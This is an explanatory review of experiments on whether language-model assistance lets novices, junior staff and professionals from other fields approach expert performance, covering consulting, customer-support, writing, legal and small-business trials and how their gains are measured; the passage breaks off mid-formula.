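# Do language models let beginners perform like experts in fields they do not know?

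## What would it mean for a beginner with AI to match an expert?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions, write code, analyse data and draft documents in almost any field, so someone who never studied statistics can now produce a statistical analysis, and someone who never worked in a laboratory can write a plan for an experiment. Since 2023, researchers in economics, management, medicine and biology have run experiments to find out how good such work is. Typically they give people with little training a model and a task, then compare the results with the work of specialists.

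These experiments are harder to compare than they look, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of "uplift", a common word for the help people get from AI. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human involved. "Beginner", "expert" and "match" also need to be defined carefully.

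### Who counts as a beginner

A person is an expert only at particular tasks. Labour economists define skill in these terms, as "a worker's endowment of capabilities for performing various tasks". A cardiologist, for example, is an expert at reading a heart trace but a novice at drafting a lease.

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field of the task, however skilled they are in other fields. A junior is starting a career in the field and has the training but lacks experience, like a first-year lawyer drafting a lease. An outsider is a trained professional who takes on a task from another occupation, such as a marketing specialist who builds a sales forecast. Most outsiders are novices at the task, though they probably bring general work habits that a school-leaver may lack, like reading a brief closely or noticing an absurd number.

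Two well-known experiments show how easily a reader can mix these people up. Both tested consultants from Boston Consulting Group working with AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gave them consulting tasks, the work they normally do. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gave them data-science tasks for which the firm would normally bring in a data scientist, so only the second experiment is about outsiders.

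The word "novice" covers a wide range of people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, based on their own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. Another 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. All of them are novices in biology, but a philosopher and a programmer would probably get different results on a task that involves code.

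### With the tool and without it

Companies often say that AI "upskills" their staff. Wiles and colleagues split this into two claims. The first is that workers can complete new tasks with AI's help, and the second is that they gain deeper knowledge and can complete the tasks without it. The researchers compare the first case to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that lets a person lift more than they otherwise could but leaves them no stronger after they take it off.

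Assisted performance is the quality of the work a person produces with AI, and unaided skill is what the same person can do without it. An experiment that measures only assisted performance cannot establish unaided skill, so researchers have to test people again without AI to measure it. Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. An employer who will always supply the tool may be content with assisted performance, but a teacher usually wants students to be able to do the work without it.

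Using AI well also seems to be an ability of its own. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a model. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI. The two abilities are only moderately related, and at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI cannot be predicted from ability when working alone. People who do best alone are therefore likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. An expert who starts using AI has an advantage in the subject but perhaps none in using the model.

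### How the experiments measure a difference

Most of the better evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign access to AI at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in anything else. They report many of the results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 30% to 70% is 40 percentage points, although the score has more than doubled. To compare tests with different scales, they divide the difference in scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of half a standard deviation lifts an average person above about 69% of the group without AI. In blind grading, the graders do not know who produced a piece of work or whether that person used AI, so their expectations cannot affect the mark.

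A drug trial can give its control group a sugar pill, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model has no placebo. Participants therefore know whether they have the model, which may change how hard they try. Some people in the control group may also use a chatbot anyway, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

### Five scores and one formula

A full comparison needs five scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

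| Who does the task | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Novice alone | 30 |
| Novice with AI | 70 |
| Expert alone | 80 |
| Expert with AI | 90 |
| Model alone, with nobody steering it | 75 |

A convenient way to put the novice's progress into one number is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (novice with AI − novice alone) / (expert − novice alone)

With AI, the novice in the table closes (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 40/50, or 80%, of the gap to the unaided expert. The same novice closes (70 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 40/60, or about 67%, of the gap to an expert who also has AI. The novice with AI scores five points below the model alone, so submitting the model's answer unchanged would have closed 90% of the gap to the unaided expert.

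All of these statements are true of the same person on the same task, so a study that leaves out one of the last two rows of the table can mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct.

An expert working without AI is the right benchmark for asking whether a novice can now do work that used to require a specialist. A client choosing which of the two to hire today needs a comparison with an expert who uses AI, because specialists can use it too. Wiles and colleagues compared their consultants with data scientists who worked without AI, and Zhang and colleagues compared their novices with experts who had no language model. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which developers or regulators are supposed to act, refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human in the comparison has AI.

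Some studies include experts who use AI, but the test is too easy to show how much it helps them. If experts score 98 out of 100 without AI, it can raise their score by at most two points, even if it would help them much more on harder problems. This ceiling effect makes novices look closer to experts than they are.

The missing model-alone score is the more common problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in eleven, came with a score for the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the human added anything. In that subset, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working separately, by 0.35 standard deviations. The 171 may not be typical of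 the rest, and results varied widely between experiments.

People using a model sometimes do better than the model does alone. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71%, while people working with GPT-4o did better than either. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 39% alone and still raised people's scores. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models alone often beat the novices who were using them. People improved with AI in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart without the model-alone score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accordingly recommends that developers publish scores for humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI.

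Wiles and colleagues instead built tasks that ChatGPT could help with but could not solve by itself, so a participant who simply copied its answer would be wrong. Any success was therefore partly the participant's own. Because they used only tasks of this kind, their result may not hold for the many tasks that a model can finish alone.

The formula is unstable when novices and experts start with similar scores. If the novice scores 30 and the expert 35, a gain of four points closes 80% of the gap, and a few lucky guesses could produce that gain. The formula also uses averages, which can hide differences between novices. Assisted novices who average 70 might all score about 70, or half might score 95 and half 45, and an employer would want to know which.

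### Knowledge distance and the jagged frontier

Two ideas help explain why AI might bring a beginner close to expert performance on one task but barely help on another.

Knowledge distance is how far a person's own training lies from the field of the task. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) use it to sort workers into three groups: insiders, whose occupation includes the task; adjacent outsiders, who come from a neighbouring occupation; and distant outsiders. It gives a rough order rather than a number. For a task in corporate tax law, an accountant is nearer than a nurse. The accountant knows some of the vocabulary and has seen what finished work looks like, so would plausibly ask a model better questions and make better use of the answers.

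The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and similar-looking tasks that it gets wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* defines it by the effect on people's work, which AI assistance improves inside the frontier and makes worse outside it. Some of the same researchers, writing in Fortune (2026), define it by what AI can do well with minimal human guidance. The two definitions usually put a task on the same side of the frontier, but a weak model that fails at a task on its own may still give a person a useful hint, as Llama-3.1-8B apparently did.

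A beginner cannot easily guess where AI will fail, because the boundary between what it can and cannot do is "jagged". The boundary does not follow what people find hard, and it moves with every new model. It has not smoothed out. In November 2026 OpenAI gave *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the AI agents its own researchers use, the subtitle "The jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. To someone outside the field, these sound like similar jobs.

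### Why the results age

Most of the trials on beginners and experts used models from 2023 to 2025. The consultants in the jagged-frontier experiment had GPT-4 in June 2023. Those in the data-science trial had a version of GPT-4 in March and April 2024, according to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier account of the trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. The novices Zhang and colleagues studied had models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

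Such delays are normal. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor was released. Slow journals are only part of the reason. Of the journal articles whose model had been superseded by publication, about four in five were already out of date when the journal received them.

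Randomised trials are the best evidence in other respects, but they tend to test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer no longer updates, and half did not specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the time that trials take, because trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials were in that group.

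According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an old result stays valid as a historical measurement but not as a basis for inferring what AI can do now. Conclusions that omit the date and the model blur this distinction. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate that about half of the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" in general. It is better to state the date prominently, as a laboratory trial with novices does in its title, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

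The models have changed a great deal in the meantime. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They base this on tests of public models by the evaluation group METR.

Results from old trials can't be corrected by assuming that assisted novices have improved as fast as the models. A better model raises the model-alone score in the table and probably raises the scores of novices and experts with AI, but it doesn't change the two unaided scores. Assisted novices should therefore close more of the gap with unaided experts, but the share of the gap they close with assisted experts could rise or fall. How much novices gain is uncertain even when the benchmark is an unaided expert. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o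 alone scored 32 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised people's scores by only 8 points more (24 versus 16), and the margins of error on those two gains overlap.

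## Does AI help juniors catch up with experienced colleagues in their own occupation?

The idea that AI helps juniors catch up with experienced colleagues comes largely from research on customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software company, which introduced a chat assistant in late 2020 and early 2021. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States, in chats of about 40 minutes. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which was released more than two years before ChatGPT, and suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

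Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth, as measured by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth didn't resolve measurably more, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. When grouped by experience, agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

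People usually quote the result on how fast new agents improved. They all started at about 1.8 resolved problems per hour. Those without the assistant needed eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those with it needed two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that an agent with two months' experience and AI performs as well as one with more than six months' experience and no AI. But agents who had the assistant from the start passed three problems per hour after five months, so an agent with two months' experience and AI was still well behind a colleague with five months' experience and AI.

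Managers decided who got the tool and when, so the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of colleagues who did not yet have it. The results of a small randomised pilot were in the same direction, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

### Passing on the best agents' practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. Its developer trained the model on past chats labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents do things that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before they offer a fix. A model trained on their chats can learn some of these habits and suggest them to a newcomer at the right moment.

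Several findings fit that account. Among agents with AI, the similarity between the language of high-skill and low-skill agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the low-skill agents changed their wording more. The agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month became about 25% more productive, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Neither finding is conclusive, because customers' questions also shape what agents write, and agents who follow more suggestions may differ from the others in other ways. The evidence on rare problems is more persuasive. With a problem's overall frequency held constant, AI shortened chats by 15% on the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent had met most often, as one would expect if the tool makes up for missing experience. Agents also kept some of their added speed during outages of the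 tool, so they may have learned something.

A randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba also found a narrower gap, but mainly in customer ratings. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job for four weeks in January and February 2024. About half received an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28 points.

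Some of that swing could be regression to the mean, since people picked for an unusually bad month tend to look better in the next one anyway. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so an agent's monthly average was partly luck. The control group should remove this effect if the analysis compares each fifth with its own controls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their data and found no strong sign of it.

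Customers of the weaker Alibaba agents were happier, but they came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The company's rules on refunds and exchanges had not changed, and the assistant gave agents no new powers to resolve problems. Among the highest-rated agents, repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suspect that these agents used the tool to handle more chats at once and left customers waiting, but the statistical support for this is fairly weak.

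### When the model's draft is the finished work

ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers in an early experiment on professional writing, though it had not been trained on the work of a firm's best employees. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 graduates in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each wrote two short pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second piece. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work blind.

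People with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the control group and scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. The correlation between grades on the first and second pieces was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 among people with ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, those who had done badly on the first piece gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grade and finished about ten minutes sooner.

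The weaker writers caught up on this task by doing very little of the writing, and people who hand in roughly the same draft will get similar grades. A third of the people in the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first draft unedited, and most of the others spent only a couple of minutes on changes. The researchers also included ChatGPT's raw output among the texts for grading, and it scored as well as the work of the people who used it.

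In law, where a fluent draft is only part of the job, the gains in quality were much smaller. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students four realistic drafting tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. According to The Hindu, 60 students took part, and their grades improved significantly only on the contract. AI saved a lot of time (32% on drafting a complaint), and about as much for fast students as for slow ones. On tasks where the model helped, the least skilled students improved the most. All the participants were students, so the trial can't compare juniors with practising lawyers.

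Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions in law exams but not with complex essays. It helped students at the bottom of the class a great deal, while those at the top did worse with it.

The newest of these experiments took place in Argentina between September and November 2025. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, using a short report with text, a chart and a table. Some of them had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course outscored people with less education by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it.

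This is the source of the claim that AI closes three-quarters of the education gap. The three-quarters figure comes from comparing the gap when nobody has AI with the gap when both groups do. The earlier definition of the share of the gap closed gives different figures for the same people. AI raised the less educated group by 1.242 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between them and educated people working without AI. Measured against educated people who also had AI, they closed 1.242 / 1.382, or about 90%, of the gap.

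But the trial compared people by education, not by years in an occupation, and Cruces and colleagues designed the task to require no knowledge of any industry. AI seems to have supplied the general reading, reasoning and writing skills that schooling develops. When everyone answered follow-up questions without AI immediately afterwards, the less educated people who had used it still scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it.

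### A task that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, tested what happens when the model's answer is bad. The experiment took place in 2023 with GPT-4, the best model then available, and the final version of the paper was published in March 2026. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI to set a baseline. The consultants were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

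About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 steps, which included coming up with ideas, identifying market segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do useful work on such tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. On average, graders gave the control group 4.4 out of 10, the GPT-4 group 5.7 and the group that also had the course 5.9.

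Weaker consultants gained the most here too. Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports an improvement of 31% for those who scored in the lower half on the practice task and 11% for those in the upper half. Cruces and colleagues cite older figures of 43% and 17%. These percentages seem to compare AI users' scores on the practice task with their later scores. If so, regression to the mean exaggerates the difference, because some people in the lower half did worse on the practice task than they usually would.

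The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material and the instructions.

Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had also taken the prompting course. On average, AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. The course had helped a little with the shoe task but seems to have done harm here, perhaps by making people more confident in the tool, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance. Graders who did not know the answer found recommendations made with AI more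 persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

Experience seems to have mattered more on this task than on the shoe launch. Consultants with shorter tenure did about as well as the others on the launch, but they were roughly 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand, after adjusting for AI access and other characteristics. That figure combines consultants with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 misled juniors more often than seniors.

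The 19-point fall comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because a 2023 model failed at it, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm AI does in consulting generally. A current model may well get the task right. But the result shows that experienced professionals doing a familiar kind of work, with money at stake, can do worse with AI than without it.

### Why weaker entrepreneurs lost ground

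AI widened the gap in a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Some of the owners got a business adviser based on GPT-4, and the researchers measured revenues and profits. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés.

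The AI adviser had no clear effect on average. But businesses that started out doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that started out doing well may have done over 15% better. The estimated loss was about 8% in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers are more confident that the effect differed between the two groups, by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, than that the stronger group benefited.

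Otis and colleagues found that the better and weaker owners differed in which pieces of advice they picked and how they carried them out. They found no sign that the better owners asked better questions, and the advice the two groups received did not explain the result either. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same researchers argue that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out.

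Much therefore depends on how often the advice is good. Suppose that a piece of good advice is worth 10 points to a weak performer but only 4 to a strong one, who already knew most of it, and that following bad advice costs either of them 10. Both follow all the good advice. The weak performer rejects one in ten pieces of bad advice and the strong performer rejects nine in ten. If p is the share of advice that is good, the average gain per piece is

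gain = p × value of good advice − (1 − p) × share of bad advice followed × 10

| Share of advice that is good | Weak performer's gain | Strong performer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.05 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | −1.4 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the experiments fairly well. The weak performer gains more when most of the advice is good, so the gap narrows. If enough of the advice is bad, the weak performer loses while the strong one still gains, as in Kenya. The formula doesn't explain why the best support agents got slightly worse, unless we add a penalty for using the tool at all, such as distraction.

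The support assistant had advantages over the Kenyan adviser. It was trained on thousands of chats about the same products, it offered nothing when it had too little training data on a topic, and the customer's next message would often reveal a bad suggestion. A shop owner who got a list of ideas from a general model had to decide which of them suited the shop, spend time or money on them, and perhaps wait months to find out whether they worked.

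The weaker agents at Alibaba probably didn't gain by telling the assistant's good suggestions from its bad ones. They used the assistant in 40.4% of chats where its diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and in 37% of chats where it didn't. The highest-rated agents used it about half as often but were barely more selective. Weak agents this unselective can gain only if most suggestions are useful, or at least harmless.

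Studies of software developers have found conflicting results. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which less experienced developers gained more from a coding assistant. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, which found that the gains went mostly to experienced ones. That analysis did not assign AI use at random, so its result may partly reflect who chose to use AI and for what.

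### Does a narrower gap make juniors experts?

Most of these studies compare weaker performers with stronger ones, not juniors with experts. Noy and Zhang's low scorers were experienced professionals, and Alibaba's best agents had less than a year in the job. Only the first customer-support study directly measures the effect of extra time in the occupation, and agents without AI in that study level off within a year. Surgeons and structural engineers take much longer to train, so helping call-centre agents become competent a few months sooner is weak evidence that AI would help juniors in those fields catch up.

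Ceiling effects can also make scores converge. In the writing experiment, people with high first grades had little room to improve on a seven-point scale, so they used ChatGPT to save time instead, even when the researchers paid a bonus for top grades. A harder task might have revealed a gap between what skilled and weak writers can do with ChatGPT. Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect in their own study and largely ruled it out, since only about 13% of the less educated AI users and 21% of the more educated ones scored near the top of the scale.

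The model can also limit scores, even when the test does not. If people submit its answer more or less unchanged, nobody scores much above the model. This happened to Noy and Zhang's writers, so their scores mostly measure how good GPT-3.5 was at press releases and are weak evidence of the writers' own ability.

Short tasks also favour juniors. Except in the field studies, the experiments gave participants a well-defined problem, all the material they needed and at most a few hours. Much of an experienced professional's value lies in deciding what the problem is and knowing things about the client that nobody wrote down. Noy and Zhang acknowledge this, and when they contacted their participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products.

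The support assistant had little to offer the best agents because it had learned from them, so their small gains don't show how much experts would gain from a tool with knowledge they lack. GPT-4 had not learned consulting from the best consultants in the experiment, and the upper half gained from using it on the shoe launch. As models improve, they may offer experts more new knowledge, and the gap could stop narrowing or widen again. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which inequality between workers can fall and then rise as AI gets better.

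The evidence is old for a claim about today's AI. Three of the studies appeared in new or final versions in 2026, but none tested a model newer than GPT-4.1, from 2025. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, November 2026) still relied on the GPT-3 study and the Argentine trial to argue that AI lets juniors catch up, and extended the argument to junior and senior accountants, though neither study tested accounting. A repeat of the consulting experiment with a current model would be more informative, particularly if it included a task that the model gets wrong and reported results for junior and senior consultants separately.

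## Can professionals use AI to do the work of specialists in another occupation?

Unlike juniors, professionals from other occupations have not trained for the job they use AI to do. Many executives hope that AI will let them do specialists' work anyway, so that a company can move a marketer to data analysis or ask an engineer to write advertising copy. Four experiments from 2024 and 2025 tested versions of this idea. Management consultants did data science, software developers wrote marketing articles, IT apprentices attempted engineers' tasks, and technical and commercial staff at a consumer-goods company came up with new products.

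### How close did consultants come to data scientists?

In their 2024 trial at Boston Consulting Group, Wiles and colleagues analysed the work of 487 consultants. One group got access to GPT-4 and up to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group got equally short training in using Google and sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant two of three tasks and allowed 90 minutes for each. Forty-four of the firm's data scientists volunteered to do the tasks without AI, and their average score was the benchmark.

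In the coding task, consultants wrote Python code to clean and merge two sets of sales data and find the top five customers. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. In the statistics task, they looked for errors in a flawed analysis plan, interpreted plots and worked out probabilities. In the prediction task, they used past results of international football matches to estimate how predictable each match was.

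The table gives the average scores in percentage points relative to the data scientists, so zero means as good as the average data scientist.

| Task | Without AI | With GPT-4 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49/63 = 78% |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20/32 = 63% |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17/43 = 40% |

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reports that consultants using GPT-4 reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task. Consultants without AI reached 37%, so GPT-4 closed 49 of the remaining 63 points, or 78% of the gap. The 86% and 78% figures describe the same result on different scales.

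Despite both figures, few consultants got the coding task completely right. Wiles and colleagues had planned to mark it as right or wrong, but only five of the 167 consultants (3%) who submitted code with GPT-4's help found all five customers, and nobody in the control group did. The researchers therefore gave credit for each of ten steps towards the answer, with more for the harder ones. Some of the assisted consultants would surely have finished with more time, but a client who wanted a list of top customers would have had little use for most of what they handed in.

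GPT-4 helped most with the later steps. It raised scores by 20 points on initial data cleaning, 44 points on handling missing and duplicate entries, and 74 points on merging and filtering. According to BCG, consultants without AI often did not get much further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields. Much of the gain therefore came from people not getting stuck. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished about nine minutes sooner than those without it.

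The researchers also made the coding task easier for outsiders by giving everyone detailed guidelines for cleaning the data. They wanted to test whether people could write working code, not whether they knew which steps to take. A data scientist normally has to work out those steps. The consultants also knew roughly what a correct result looked like, since many of them regularly clean data at work with tools that need no code.

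There are many reasonable ways to estimate how predictable a football match is, so Wiles and colleagues scored the prediction task by how far each consultant's estimates were from those of the closest data scientist. The benchmark on this task is a perfect score, apparently because each data scientist's answer was compared with itself. Another competent data scientist who chose a different method would have scored lower, so the consultants may have closed somewhat more than 40% of the real gap in quality.

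On the statistics task, GPT-4 raised scores by 39 points on finding errors in the analysis plan, but by only 19 on questions about plots and 7 on probability. A version of GPT-4 also graded the free-text answers, and a data scientist checked its grading. But a model might still give higher scores to answers written in its own style, which would inflate the assisted group's scores.

### Equal to a data scientist, or just not proven worse?

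In an earlier version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with GPT-4 did "just as well as the data scientists on the coding task". In the 2026 version, they reject the hypothesis that the consultants performed as well as expert data scientists. The consultants' gains over the control group are the same in both versions, so new consultant scores can't explain the change in their conclusion.

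The earlier claim relied on a common way of reading statistics. The assisted consultants scored 14 points below the data scientists on coding, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) of 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way:

−14 ± 1.96 × 8.3 = −30 to +2

That range just includes zero, so at the usual threshold the researchers could not rule out that the two groups did equally well, but they also could not rule out that the consultants did 30 points worse. The range is so wide partly because only 31 data scientists did the coding task. Failing to find a difference in a small sample does not show that the groups are equal, and the best single estimate was always that the consultants did worse.

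Wiles and colleagues may have adopted a looser threshold for the 2026 version or tested the three tasks together. Either change could explain how the same scores led to the new conclusion. Whatever the reason, the new conclusion fits the estimates better. The earlier version had already ruled out equal performance on statistics and prediction. The 2026 version still reports that consultants with some coding skills perform "just as well" as data scientists on coding and statistics. That claim warrants the same caution because it is about an even smaller group.

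### Prior knowledge mattered most on the open-ended task

The consultants rated their own coding skills before the trial, so we can see how much prior knowledge helped. The scores in this table are derived from the researchers' estimates, again in percentage points relative to data scientists.

| Task | Never coded, without AI | Never coded, with GPT-4 | Competent coder, without AI | Competent coder, with GPT-4 |
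|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −71 | −16 | −56 | −5 |
| Statistics | −45 | −14 | −21 | −5 |
| Prediction | −43 | −34 | −47 | −20 |

On coding and statistics, GPT-4 narrowed the gap between people who had never coded and competent coders. On prediction, the two groups did about equally badly without AI. With it, the competent coders gained 27 points, while those who had never coded gained only 9, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 helped competent coders more on prediction.

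BCG's explanation is that GPT-4 tended to get the goal of the prediction task wrong when people pasted in the whole question. People did better if they split the problem into parts and told the model their goal. BCG suggests that people learn to do this by coding, and calls it an "engineering mindset". That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign coding experience, so competent coders may have done better because they were also better at mathematics or more patient with technical problems.

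### Equal outlines, unequal articles

In 2024, the British online trading company IG Group ran a trial mainly about knowledge distance. Vendraminelli and colleagues recruited 78 of its employees: 12 web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's website, 26 marketing specialists who did related work but did not write such articles, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each participant outlined an article on investing, including its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. A randomly chosen group could use the company's own AI tools.

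Graders scored the work from 1 to 5. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) and *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) give these average scores.

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

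With AI, both groups of outsiders wrote better outlines than web analysts who worked without it. The marketing specialists closed 146% (1.14 / 0.78) of the gap with these analysts, and the technology specialists closed 129%. When the analysts also had AI, the two groups closed 106% and 94% of the gap, respectively. This is one of the few results in which outsiders caught up with specialists who had the same tool.

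On the article itself, the technology specialists scored about the same with AI as without it. The two scores were 3.38 and 3.42, but the published accounts disagree on which is which. The technology specialists closed almost none of the gap with the web analysts, while the marketing specialists came within 0.04 points of them. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

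The tool still saved a lot of time. Averaged over all participants, outlining took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. An employer who only needs a passable article might be happy to have a developer write it with AI.

According to the researchers, outsiders find outlines easier to write than finished articles because outlines follow a template. Someone who has never written for a trading website can still tell whether a list of headings and keywords covers the subject. Writing a finished article involves many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what might persuade a reader to open an account, and people learn to make those decisions mostly by doing the job.

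### Did the technology staff make good drafts worse?

Interviews after the experiment suggested what had gone wrong. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes technology specialists who treated the article like technical documentation, which should be short, clear and direct. They removed what looked to them like marketing spin, cut the text below the length that helps a page rank well in search engines, and deleted lines inviting readers to take the next step, which they thought unnecessary. One data scientist instead "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'", without really understanding what the tool's output was meant to do.

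Most of these edits were sensible by the standards of the professionals' own occupation. A developer who removes padding from a manual, for example, improves it. But applying those standards in another field can make the work worse, and a complete novice with no strong views on writing might have scored higher by leaving the draft alone.

Harvard Business Review gives a different account, in which many of the technology specialists copied and pasted the AI's text because they did not know how to improve it. Bojinov, who helped run the experiment, similarly told the workplace publication Charter that people working in a field they do not understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model." He said they may catch a blatant mistake but can't otherwise improve the work.

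Both things probably happened, since different people did different things, but they have different consequences. Think of the final score as

final quality = quality of the AI's draft + value of the person's changes

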